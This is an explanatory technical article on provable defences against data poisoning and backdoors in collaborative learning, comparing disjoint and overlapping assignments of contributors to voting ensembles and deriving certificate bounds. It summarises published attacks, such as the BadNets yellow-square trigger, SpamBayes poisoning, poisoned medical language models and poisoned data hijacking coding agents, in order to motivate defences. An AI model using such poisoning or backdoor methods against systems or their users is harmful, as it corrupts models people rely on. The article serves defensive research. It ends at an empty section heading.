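# Coding-theoretic assignment of training data to voting ensembles that tolerate malicious contributors

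## How does an ensemble that votes resist corrupted training data?

An ensemble is a set of models that each answer the same question and vote on the final answer. If each model trains on a different subset of the data, someone who corrupts part of the data can affect only the models trained on that part, and the other models may outvote them. How well this works depends on which model trains on whose data. *On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) represents this assignment as a table of zeros and ones and treats designing the table as a problem in coding theory, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering messages from damaged signals.

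A contributor is one source of training data, such as a person, a phone or a hospital. There are n contributors. An attacker is a malicious contributor, and at most k attackers act together.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means manipulating training data to change how the trained model behaves. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, give the example of SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. An attacker sends spam containing many words from ordinary correspondence. Once those messages enter the training set as spam, the filter treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts marking legitimate email as spam.

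People are already trying to poison training data. In January 2026, Landymore reported on a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect, though nobody has shown that it damages any model (*Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described how poisoned datasets could be used to hijack coding agents (*Trained to betray*).

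A backdoor makes a model give a label of the attacker's choosing when a hidden trigger appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one into a detector of American traffic signs. They superimposed a small yellow square on training images of stop signs, relabelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained the detector on them along with clean images. It then classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

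Developers usually check a new model by measuring its accuracy on validation data, meaning examples held back from training. This check misses the backdoor almost entirely. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, because the validation images had no yellow squares on them. Gu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on collaborative learning, which corrupted 10% of the data and made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, an error that anyone with a validation set would have noticed. In the *BadNets* scenario, the attacker controls the whole training process, which a contributor normally doesn't, but the traffic-sign attack needed only doctored examples and false labels.

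A model poisoned without a trigger can also pass standard tests. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on a popular text collection by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to propagate medical errors, yet they matched uncorrupted models on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models.

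### One model for everybody

In collaborative learning, several parties jointly train a model on their data. In federated learning, its most common form, the raw data stay with the contributors. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) applied it to 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The hospitals that benefited were mainly those with little data of their own. Performance was measured by AUC, which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). At the smallest hospital, one of the shared models raised the AUC by 0.37, but the confidence interval was wide (0.09 to 0.63) because there were only 86 patients. At most hospitals, the interval for the gain included zero. The study assumed that every hospital was honest.

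Without that assumption, a single shared model is a poor arrangement. In each round of federated training, a server sends out the current model, contributors adjust it on their own data and return the adjustments, and the server combines them into one set of parameters that everyone uses. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who relabels cars with a particular stripe pattern as birds and scales up the resulting adjustment so that the shared model makes the same mistake.

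Servers can try to suppress adjustments that look like statistical outliers. These defences, called Byzantine-robust methods, can limit how far the model's parameters move, but Cao and colleagues point out that they cannot guarantee that the label for a particular input stays the same. Qiao and colleagues add that a backdoored model learns two tasks, classifying normal inputs correctly and responding to the trigger as the attacker intends. A proof that training converges on the first task does not rule out the model also learning the second.

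### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replaced the single model with an ensemble. Their method splits the training data into q disjoint parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote among the q models. For images, partition-and-vote methods remain the state of the art in provable defence against poisoning, according to Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*.

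The defender first splits the training data into q parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any piece of data into a number. The remainder when a sample's number is divided by q determines its part. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the number. The rule must depend only on the sample itself. If the defender instead numbered the samples in order and assigned them to the parts in rotation, inserting one sample at the start would shift every later sample into a different part and could change all q models.

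Training must be deterministic, because the argument holds only if a model whose part of the data has not changed comes out exactly the same. Neural networks normally depend on random starting values and the order of the training examples, so the defender fixes the random seed and sorts the examples in each part.

Then the models vote, and the label with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed ordering.

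Inserting or removing one sample changes one part, and so at most one vote. This gives a certificate, a proved number of corruptions up to which a given prediction cannot change. Suppose that out of 50 models, 35 vote "stop", 10 vote "speed limit", and 5 vote for other labels, so "stop" leads by 25 votes. An attacker does the most damage by moving votes from "stop" to "speed limit", and each move shrinks the lead by two. After 12 moves "stop" still wins 23 to 22, but after 13 it loses 22 to 23. The certificate is therefore 12, half the lead rounded down.

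The general formula has one correction, for ties. Write $v_c$ for the votes of the winning label c and $v_{c'}$ for the votes of any other label c′. The prediction withstands up to

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\left(v_{c'}+\mathbf{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

changed votes, where the bracketed term is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise. With 35 votes against 10 it makes no difference. With 34 against 10, twelve changed votes produce a tie at 22, so the certificate is 12 if "stop" wins ties and 11 if it loses them.

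The defender can use this theorem without having seen clean data, because it holds for any training set, including one that already contains poison. If the ensemble votes 35 to 10 for "stop" and attackers have changed at most 12 of the models, then the untouched ensemble would also have chosen "stop", though that label might still be wrong. The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, and it has to be computed separately for each input because the lead varies.

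No certificate can exceed q/2, even when the models are unanimous, so a defender who wants large certificates needs many parts, which leaves less data in each. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, the average accuracy of the individual models fell from 56% with 50 parts to 23% with 1,000. With 50 parts, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions.

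### Counting samples and counting contributors

A certificate of 12 changed votes covers 12 inserted or deleted samples but only 6 altered images. Inserting or deleting a sample changes only one part of the training data, and so can change only one model. Altering an image can change two models, because the hash value that determines its part depends on its content. The altered image may move to a different part, which changes the training data for both parts' models.

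If the defender assigns samples by hashing something the attacker cannot change, an altered sample stays in its part and affects one model instead of two. For example, if the attacker can change labels but not images, the defender can hash the image alone. Cao and colleagues apply this idea to whole contributors. Their server groups contributors by hashing their user IDs, which nobody can change after registration, and trains one model per group. A malicious contributor can then rewrite all of its data or send back any adjustment it likes, but it affects only its own group's model. The same formula now counts contributors instead of samples, so a vote of 35 to 10 withstands 12 malicious contributors, no matter how much data each holds. But each account counts as a contributor, so if an attacker simulates many smartphones on one computer, a possibility that Cao and colleagues raise, every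 fake phone counts toward the 12.

Gosch and colleagues state the general rule, which compares half the lead with the number of poisoned objects multiplied by the number of parts that each can reach. The rule does not require the parts to be disjoint, so a contributor's data can go to two models, or to ten, provided that the defender counts all of them.

### The assignment as a matrix

Once subsets may overlap, it helps to write the whole assignment down. The code matrix H has one row for each of the m models and one column for each of the n contributors. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if model i trains on the data of contributor j, and 0 if it does not. Here are three such matrices for six contributors, all from Qiao and colleagues:

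$$H_{\text{disjoint}}=\begin{array}{l|cccccc}\text{model 1}&1&1&0&0&0&0\\\text{model 2}&0&0&1&1&0&0\\\text{model 3}&0&0&0&0&1&1\end{array}$$

$$H_{\text{random}}=\begin{array}{l|cccccc}\text{model 1}&1&0&0&1&0&0\\\text{model 2}&0&1&1&0&0&0\\\text{model 3}&0&0&1&0&1&0\\\text{model 4}&0&0&0&1&0&1\end{array}$$

$$H_{\text{overlap}}=\begin{array}{l|cccccc}\text{model 1}&1&1&1&1&0&0\\\text{model 2}&1&1&0&0&1&1\\\text{model 3}&0&0&1&1&1&1\end{array}$$

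Each row shows which contributors supply training data to one model, and each column shows which models one contributor can influence. Deep Partition Aggregation, applied to contributors, corresponds to a matrix like the disjoint one, with exactly one 1 in each column. If contributor 1 is malicious in the disjoint matrix, it can corrupt only model 1, and models 2 and 3 can outvote that model.

In the random matrix, each model draws two contributors by chance, and some contributors reach more models than others. Contributor 1 reaches one of the four models, while contributor 3 reaches two, which is enough to force a tie. Cao and colleagues also tested random groups. Training a model for every possible group is rarely feasible (100 contributors in groups of ten allow about 17 trillion groups), so the server trains models on only a random sample of groups. The certificate then holds with a high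 probability chosen by the defender, not with certainty.

The overlapping matrix has three models, like the disjoint one, but each trains on data from four contributors. The row weight r is the smallest number of contributors that any model trains on, which is 4 here and 2 in the other two matrices. The data utilisation ratio, r/n, is the share of contributors that each model learns from, which is 4/6 for the overlapping design and 2/6 for the others. This equals the share of the data only if every contributor supplies the same amount, which is not the case here because one hospital has only 86 patients.

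Higher utilisation also lets the average attacker reach more of the ensemble. If every row of H contains r ones, the matrix contains mr ones in total, so the average column contains mr/n. The average contributor therefore reaches a share r/n of the models, which is the same as the fraction of contributors each model learns from.

Low utilisation does more harm when contributors hold different mixes of data, as real contributors do. The literature calls such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). If the mixes were similar, a model trained on a third of the contributors would in effect train on a smaller version of the full dataset and lose only some accuracy. But suppose that contributors 1 and 2 have photographed only stop signs. In the disjoint design, model 1 trains only on their photographs, so its vote is useless whenever a speed-limit sign appears. In the overlapping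 design, it also trains on data from contributors 3 and 4. Qiao and colleagues found that disjoint partitions lost the most accuracy on clean data, and that the loss grew as the contributors' mixtures of classes became more uneven.

Very small parts cause the same problem even when contributors don't differ. Gosch and colleagues split the labels of Cora-ML, a citation network whose documents fall into seven classes, into 281 parts. The average part contained four labels, so a model trained on it saw no examples of at least three classes. Even with 80 parts, the vote's accuracy was close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on all the data.

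### What the attacker is assumed to do

In the overlapping matrix, each contributor's data is used to train two of the three models, so a single attacker can win a majority vote. A model is exposed if its training subset includes data from at least one attacker, and clean otherwise. Whether the design is still useful depends on what one assumes about the exposed models.

Under arbitrary corruption, every exposed model may output any label, in any combination across the models. The certificate of Deep Partition Aggregation makes this pessimistic assumption, letting one bad sample change a model's vote to any label. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels it would take to change each model's vote. With this calculation, for very wide neural networks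 on CIFAR-10, 10 models could withstand up to 26.5% more label flips on the median test image than 1,000 models under the worst-case assumption. But a guarantee against arbitrary corruption holds whatever the attacker does, and a defender can rely on it without inside knowledge of the models.

Full corruption is the assumption that every exposed model outputs the same attacker-chosen label on a triggered input. Qiao and colleagues derive it from two other assumptions, independence and determinism. Independence means that a backdoor that works in a model trained on everyone's data also works in a model trained on data from any subset of contributors that includes the attacker. Determinism means that the same input with the same trigger always produces the same wrong label. The attack then leaves a regular pattern in the votes. A decoder, which is the rule that turns the models' outputs into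 a final label, can exploit this pattern.

Suppose there is at most one attacker, clean models are always right, and the three models of the overlapping design vote "speed limit", "speed limit" and "stop". Under full corruption, an attacker always corrupts exactly two of the three models, so the label with two votes must be the attacker's and the sign is a stop sign. A decoder that knows the matrix can therefore choose the correct label even though only a minority of the models voted for it.

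Under arbitrary corruption, the same three votes are ambiguous. Contributor 1 may have corrupted models 1 and 2, in which case the sign is a stop sign. But the votes would be the same if the sign were a speed-limit sign and contributor 3, who reaches models 1 and 3, had corrupted only model 3. No decoder can be right in both cases.

Ruling out such confusion under arbitrary corruption requires every pair of contributors to be missing together from at least one model. That model is clean whichever of the two is the attacker, so its vote resolves the confusion. Six contributors form 15 pairs. If each of three models trains on three contributors, each omits 3 pairs, so the ensemble covers at most 9, which is too few. If each trains on two contributors, each omits 6 pairs, and the disjoint matrix covers all 15. With three models, six contributors and one attacker, each model can therefore train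 on a third of the contributors if the guarantee must hold against arbitrary corruption, and on two thirds if the defender is willing to assume full corruption.

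## How much data can each model see if a plain majority must hold?

With three models and one attacker, each model can see data from at most a third of the contributors if the guarantee must hold against arbitrary corruption. A larger ensemble can raise that share, but under a plain majority vote the share always stays below one half and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attackers.

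If clean models always answer correctly and exposed models may output anything, the exposed models do the most damage when they all vote for the same wrong label. The true label then wins if the clean models outnumber the exposed ones. A tie is not enough, because the tie-breaking rule may favour the wrong label. So fewer than half of the models may be exposed, whichever k contributors are malicious.

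### Disjoint groups

In a disjoint design each attacker reaches one model, so k attackers in k different groups expose k models. The other m − k models outnumber them only if m is at least 2k + 1. If the groups are equal, each model therefore trains on data from at most 1/(2k + 1) of the contributors, which is a third for one attacker, a fifth for two and a twenty-first for ten.

Qiao and colleagues give 1/(2k+1) as the bound for majority voting in general. Their explanation relies on disjoint groups, but they also apply the bound to random matrices with overlapping subsets. Overlapping subsets can slightly exceed it.

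### The limit for overlapping subsets

Suppose that every model trains on at least r of the n contributors. There are C(n,k) possible sets of k attackers, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that trains on exactly r contributors is clean if all k attackers are among the other n − r, which is true for C(n−r,k) of those sets. A model that trains on more than r contributors is clean for fewer sets.

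Now draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each possible set of attackers, and tick every cell where the model is clean. In each row, the ticked share is at most C(n−r,k)/C(n,k), so the same is true of the whole table and of the average column. At least one column has no more ticks than the average. If the attackers happen to be the set in that column, the share of clean models is at most

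$$\frac{\binom{n-r}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}=\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-r-i}{n-i}.$$

The defender doesn't know who the attackers are and has to survive the worst column, so this ratio must exceed one half.

*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) proves the same limit for a different problem, in which each voter sees only some features of the input and an attacker corrupts a few features. Applied to contributors, the proof also shows how to find a damaging set of attackers with a greedy search, which at each step adds the contributor who reaches the most models that are still clean. After i choices, n − i contributors remain. If h models are still clean, each of them uses at least r of those contributors, so some contributor reaches at least hr/(n−i) of the clean models. Multiplying together the share of clean models that stays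 clean at each step gives the product above.

Training a separate model on each possible set of r contributors attains the limit. All sets of k attackers then do equal damage, so every column of the table matches the average. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed this ensemble in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. When the models are unanimous, the paper's certificate reduces to the condition that the ratio exceeds one half. They also proved that certifying tolerance of more attackers from the vote shares requires an assumption about the training algorithm.

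### Two small ensembles

With five contributors, one of them an attacker, training one model on each pair of contributors gives ten models. The attacker belongs to four of the pairs, so four models are exposed and six are clean. Each model trains on data from 40% of the contributors. A disjoint design needs three groups, with two, two and one contributors, so each group would contain 33% of the contributors on average. Three contributors per model would be too many, because the attacker would then reach six of the ten models.

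With eight contributors, two attackers and two contributors per model, there are 28 models, one for each pair. Each attacker belongs to seven pairs, but they share one, so together they expose 13 models and leave 15 clean. If they had reached 14 different models, the vote would have been tied. Each model sees 25% of the contributors, compared with an average of 20% in the five groups of a disjoint design.

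### Many contributors

When n is large compared with k, the product is close to $(1-r/n)^k$, and the condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{n}<1-2^{-1/k}.$$

Every factor in the exact product is at most 1 − r/n, so a smaller n never allows a larger share than this. For large k, the right-hand side is about (ln 2)/k, or 0.69/k, and the disjoint limit is about 0.5/k, so the gain from overlap approaches a factor of 1.39.

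The way the defender draws the subsets matters little. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares three random methods: drawing samples without replacement, drawing them with replacement, and including each sample independently with a fixed probability. For subsets of about 1,000 from 50,000 samples, all three methods needed nearly the same lead in the vote to withstand a given number of poisoned samples. The paper counts samples, while the argument here counts contributors. The formula is easy to see with independent inclusion. If each contributor enters a model with probability p, the model avoids all k attackers with probability $(1-p)^k$.

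Part of the gain comes from rounding. With three disjoint groups, one attacker can expose a third of the models, well short of the half that would defeat the vote, but two groups would be too few. Overlapping designs can bring the exposed share much closer to one half. The rest of the gain comes from attackers reaching the same models. In a disjoint design they can always choose different groups, but if there is a model for every subset, some models include data from several attackers, and a second attacker does not add to the number of exposed models by reaching one that is already exposed.

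### Cheaper overlapping designs

Training a model for every subset quickly becomes impractical, but a defender can get part of the gain from far fewer models. The defender arranges the n contributors in a circle, trains the first model on r of them, and shifts the selection by one place for each further model, which produces at most n models. Mesterharm and colleagues describe such cyclic designs and prove that k attackers can influence at most a fraction kr/n of the models. The majority therefore holds whenever r/n is below 1/(2k).

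| Attackers | Disjoint groups | Cyclic design (below) | Every subset (below) | Every subset relative to disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 29.3% | 1.46 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 16.7% | 20.6% | 1.44 |
| 5 | 9.1% | 10% | 12.9% | 1.42 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 5% | 6.7% | 1.41 |

For one attacker, the cyclic design is as good as training on every subset. In the example with five contributors, five models are enough, each trained on one of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 1). Any attacker then exposes two models and leaves three clean.

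An ensemble needs at least five models to give each one data from 40% of the contributors. If each of m models sees r of the n contributors, some contributor reaches at least mr/n models. For odd m, the vote tolerates at most (m − 1)/2 exposed models, so r/n can be at most 1/2 − 1/(2m). This limit is 33% for three models, 40% for five, 43% for seven and 49.5% for 101, so most of the benefit comes from adding the first few models. An even number of models does worse because the vote can tie.

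With several attackers, the cyclic design loses most of its advantage. In the example with eight contributors, a circle of eight models fails because two attackers who are not neighbours expose four models and force a tie. The defender can still use fewer than 28 models by giving them unequal votes. The defender trains one model on each of the 15 pairs that six of the contributors form, and one more on the remaining two contributors, which gets four votes. Two attackers then control at most 9 of the 19 votes. This design takes 16 models, compared with five for the disjoint design, and relies heavily on the four-vote model being right.

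The experiments by Qiao and colleagues do not distinguish between the two limits. Majority voting did poorly above 1/(2k+1), but every combination they tested either satisfies both limits or violates both. They used random matrices with 12 contributors, 4 or 6 contributors per model, and one to three attackers.

### The limit in real ensembles

Cao and colleagues tested the ensemble of all subsets on smartphone sensor data from 30 people, training models to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. They trained one model on each of the 435 possible pairs of people. By the formula, eight attackers leave 53% of the models clean and nine leave 48%. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and certifies against a given number of attackers. In their measurements, it fell to zero at nine attackers. Fifteen disjoint pairs could tolerate seven attackers,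 so the other 420 models added protection against one more.

In their other experiment, Cao and colleagues divided MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, among 1,000 simulated contributors and trained 500 models, each on data from ten contributors chosen at random. An ensemble with a model for every possible set of ten could in theory withstand 66 attackers, but the sampled ensemble's certified accuracy fell to zero at 61. Sampling accounts for the difference, because even if all 500 models agree, this shows only that at least 96.8% of all possible models would agree, at their chosen confidence level. A hundred disjoint groups of ten can withstand 49 attackers, but each contributor then helps to train only one model, compared with an average of five in the sampled ensemble.

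Random groups are a poor choice when the defender can train only a few models. In the later *FLCert* experiments, Cao and colleagues reused the activity data with only 15 random pairs, and the ensemble could not certify its predictions against even one malicious contributor. Even when all 15 models agree, they provide too little evidence about how models trained on the other 420 pairs would vote. With 500 groups, the ensemble again certified some predictions against eight attackers, but it required much more computation and communication.

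### When clean models disagree

All these limits assume that the clean models are always right. In practice, the true label leads by some share g of the votes before any attack, and the certificate of Cao, Jia and Gong then requires C(n−r,k)/C(n,k) to exceed 1 − g/2. For a unanimous vote, g is 1, which gives the one half used above.

A smaller lead also reduces the advantage of overlap. With many contributors and many attackers, the gain over disjoint groups is a factor of 1.39 for a unanimous vote, about 1.28 when the lead is 80% of the votes, and about 1.15 when it is 50%. When the lead is smaller, the attackers need to expose fewer models, so they waste less effort on models they have already reached. There is little reason to use overlap on inputs where the models often disagree.

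### Larger gains from other changes

Disjoint groups may already be within a constant factor of the best possible defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient training method needs *n* clean samples for an accurate prediction, then the number of poisoned samples any defence can tolerate in a training set of size *N* is at most proportional to *N*/*n*. They prove this for several simplified tasks, including one in which the data of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. If the conjecture holds in general, Deep Partition Aggregation, which uses disjoint groups, and its overlapping extension, Finite Aggregation, are both optimal up to a constant factor.

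The limits derived above have the same form when contributors replace samples. If a model needs data from r contributors, disjoint groups tolerate about 0.5n/r attackers and overlapping subsets about 0.69n/r. Reducing r can therefore help more than rearranging the subsets. Wang and colleagues reduced the data each model needs by using data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. With augmentation, models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on a set of traffic signs. The data could then be split into more, smaller parts, and at similar certified accuracy the ensemble tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

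A defender can also keep the groups disjoint and choose more carefully who goes into each. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) rejected overlapping groups because they require more training and because random overlap can give weak guarantees when there are few attackers. In their method, each contributor first trains briefly on its own data and sends the resulting adjustment to the server. The server uses these adjustments to infer which contributors hold similar data, and spreads similar contributors across groups. In tests where different sets of contributors held entirely different classes of images, the ensemble tolerated nearly twice as many attackers as one with random groups.

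That figure comes from groups that the server formed while everyone was honest. An attacker who sends a false adjustment might also change how the server groups other contributors, and so affect more than one model. Nakada and colleagues address this only in part, by simulating attacks. Hashing user IDs avoids this problem but produces less balanced groups.

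## What have overlapping subsets gained in certified robustness?

On standard image benchmarks, overlapping subsets have raised certified accuracy by up to five percentage points, but this required training up to 32 times more models. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) achieved these gains with Finite Aggregation, an extension of Deep Partition Aggregation. In the designs described so far, overlap helps most when all the models agree, because attackers then waste effort on models they have already reached. Finite Aggregation instead helps only when the models disagree, because it counts more exactly how many votes each poisoned sample can change.

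### Split, spread and vote

The defender chooses two numbers, q and the spreading degree d. A hash function splits the training data into qd small parts. The defender then trains qd models, using each part to train d of them. The models vote as before.

The defender numbers the parts and the models from 0 to qd − 1 and draws d different offsets once, with a fixed random seed. Part j goes to the models numbered j plus each offset, wrapping around to 0 after the last model. With six parts, six models and offsets 0 and 1, part 0 goes to models 0 and 1, and part 5 goes to models 5 and 0. Every model receives exactly d parts. With d = 1, the scheme is Deep Partition Aggregation.

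Each model trains on d of the qd parts, or about 1/q of the data, and each sample reaches d of the qd models, or 1/q of the votes. The amount of data per model and the share of votes that one poisoned sample can affect are therefore the same as with q disjoint parts.

Overlapping subsets change the certificate. Deep Partition Aggregation assumes that every poisoned sample turns a vote for the winner into a vote for its closest rival, which shrinks the lead by two votes. This is possible because the parts are disjoint, so an attacker can always target models that vote for the winner. In Finite Aggregation, an attacker who poisons a part controls all d models trained on it, some of which may already vote for the rival or a third label.

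Let c be the winning label and c′ a rival. Of the d models that part j reaches, suppose that $a_j$ vote for c and $b_j$ vote for c′. In the worst case, all d models switch to c′. Each former vote for c shrinks the lead by two, each vote for a third label shrinks it by one, and the votes for c′ change nothing. The total damage is

$$2a_j+(d-a_j-b_j)=d+a_j-b_j .$$

The defender computes this number for every part and adds up the k largest. If $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the two labels' votes, k poisoned samples cannot make c′ win as long as

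$$\sum_{\text{k largest}}\left(d+a_j-b_j\right)\;\le\; v_c-v_{c'}-\mathbf{1}[c'<c].$$

The prediction is certified if this holds for every rival c′. Here k is the number of insertions and deletions, and altering a sample counts as one deletion and one insertion. If the defender forms the parts by hashing user IDs, k is instead the number of malicious contributors.

### An example with cats and dogs

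Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with an image of a cat. Six models trained on disjoint parts of the training data cast three votes for "cat" and one each for "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned sample can change a "cat" vote to "dog", which produces a tie at two votes each.

Now let q = 6 and d = 2, which gives twelve models, and keep the votes in the same proportions, with six for "cat" and two for each of the other classes. The models stand in a circle, and each part of the training data goes to two neighbours. If the "cat" votes alternate with the others, every part reaches exactly one model that votes "cat". Poisoning a part that reaches a "cat" and a "deer" vote can turn both into "dog" votes, which cuts the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 2 + 1 = 3 votes. If the part reaches a "cat" and a "dog" vote, the lead can fall by only 2. Since "cat" leads "dog" by four, it still wins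 after any single sample is poisoned, by five votes to four in the worst case.

The certificate depends on which models cast which votes. If two neighbouring models both voted "cat", poisoning the part they share could cut the lead by four votes and force a tie, as in the disjoint design. If all twelve models voted "cat", the lead would be qd votes and poisoning any one part could cut it by 2d. The certificate would then be about q/2, no better than with disjoint parts.

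### Gains on image benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table gives the setting with the largest gain for each value of q shown.

| Dataset | q | Disjoint models | Overlapping models | Poisoned samples | Certified accuracy, disjoint | Certified accuracy, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 1,200 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
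| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 50 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 250 | 4,000 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 100 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

The gains were smaller at other attack sizes. On CIFAR-10 with q = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy rose by 2.25 points against three poisoned samples and by 0.57 points against twenty. The gains also required many models. Against ten poisoned samples, certified accuracy rose by 0.18 points with d = 5, 0.96 with d = 8 and 2.41 with d = 16. In a few settings with small d, it fell slightly. Ensembles with different values of d use different models, which accounts for some of this variation.

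Accuracy on clean data barely changed. For CIFAR-10 with q = 50, accuracy was 70.15% with disjoint parts and 70.44% with d = 32, and the average single model scored about 56% in both cases. Wang and colleagues also applied both certificates to the same 1,600 models to isolate the effect of the finer count. The finer count gave a larger certificate for 38% of the test images, with an average gain of 1.18 poisoned samples on those images.

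Choosing the right q can affect certified robustness far more than overlap does. Against twenty poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 250 disjoint models certify 34.01% of the test images, while 1,600 overlapping models with q = 50 certify only 19.93%. Against ten poisoned samples, q = 50 is better. A defender who roughly knows the number of attackers should therefore choose q first, then use any remaining computation to increase d.

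### Counting each exposed model once

Finite Aggregation adds up the damage from each poisoned sample, even when several samples affect the same models. This simplifies the calculation but discards the advantage of overlap that the majority limit relies on.

In the ensemble with one model for each of the 28 pairs of eight contributors, two attackers reach seven models each but only 13 together, because they share one. If all 28 models agree, the lead is 28 votes, and each corrupted model can reduce it by two. Adding the damage from each attacker separately gives 14 + 14 = 28 votes, the entire lead, so the prediction is certified only if its label wins ties. Counting the shared model once gives 26 votes, so the prediction is certified however ties are broken.

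*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed how to do the exact count for any assignment of data to models. Bagging means training models on resampled subsets of the data and letting them vote. The paper formulates the attack as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Each training sample has a variable that is 1 if the attacker poisons it and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables may not exceed the attacker's budget. A model is exposed if its subset contains at least one poisoned sample. The winning label loses the votes of all exposed models that chose it, and a rival label gains the votes of all exposed models that had not already chosen the rival.

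The program also computes the largest number of predictions across the whole test set that one set of poisoned samples can change. A certificate for a single image lets the attacker choose the best poison for that image, but an attacker poisons the training data only once, and the samples that would flip one prediction may not affect another. The computed maximum is exact if the defender knows only the subsets and the votes, and assumes that exposed models may output anything.

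Guaranteed accuracy rises, even with a single poisoned sample, if the attacker must use the same poison for every test image. With 50 models trained on disjoint subsets of CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues could certify 67.85% of the test images individually. Under the same-poison condition, the guaranteed accuracy was 68.79%. This gain of 0.94 points required no extra models. Training 32 times as many models on overlapping subsets raised the individually certified figure by 1.07 points.

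The exact program is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues split the test set into small groups, solve the program for each and add up the changed predictions. This total assumes that the attacker can use different poison for each group, so it overstates the damage and the guarantee remains valid. The running time grows in proportion to the number of test inputs.

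They also asked how few samples an attacker needs to reach more than half of the models, which is enough to overturn every prediction. In the code matrix, this number is the size of the smallest set of columns that together have a 1 in more than half of the rows. If no sample reaches more than Γ of the m models, the attacker needs more than m/(2Γ) samples. Random subsets have no such cap, and some samples land in many of them by chance.

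Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 simple classifiers trained on bank marketing data, each on 5% of the samples. An insertion or deletion counted as one toward the poisoning budget, and a modification as two. With random subsets, a budget of two was enough to change all 10,000 test predictions. With disjoint subsets chosen by a hash function, at least 9,209 predictions stayed the same. Considering all the predictions together made the largest proportional difference for small attacks. With disjoint subsets and a budget of one, it cut the number of predictions at risk from 401 to 282, but with a budget of five only from 5,314 to 5,070. A larger budget gives the attacker more combinations to choose from, which makes it easier to find one that changes most of the vulnerable predictions at once.

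For ensembles with overlap, Chen and colleagues proposed hash bagging, which splits the same data several times with different hash functions and trains one model on each part. On the bank data, adding a second split, which brought the total to 40 models, left the guarantees roughly unchanged because each sample could then affect two of 40 votes instead of one of 20. An attacker who inserts samples can look for one whose hash values send it to the most damaging part in every split. In Finite Aggregation, the attacker can choose from only qd combinations of models. Contributors with fixed IDs are similarly constrained, since each can affect only the models in its own column of the matrix.

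### Random subsets and the risk of error

If d grows without limit and the spreading is random, each sample is included in each model's training set independently with probability 1/q. Finite Aggregation then becomes an ensemble trained on random subsets. Nobody can train infinitely many models, so the defender trains a random selection of them, and the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

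On CIFAR-10, Deep Partition Aggregation certifies more than 46% of the test images against ten poisoned samples and about 34% against twenty. According to Wang and colleagues, the two leading certificates for random subsets reach less than 40% and 25%, with a 0.1% chance of error. The comparison is slightly unfair to random subsets, since their certificates cover a somewhat more general kind of attack. But the error probability is a drawback for an online service, because the 0.1% applies to a test set of fixed size and the risk of a false certificate grows as the service answers more queries.

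Sampling error accounts for only part of the difference. The random-subset certificates depend only on the lead, not on which models each sample reaches. Wang and colleagues proved that the finer count also applies to an infinite ensemble of random subsets, though the defender could not compute it exactly.

### Asking the models for a second choice

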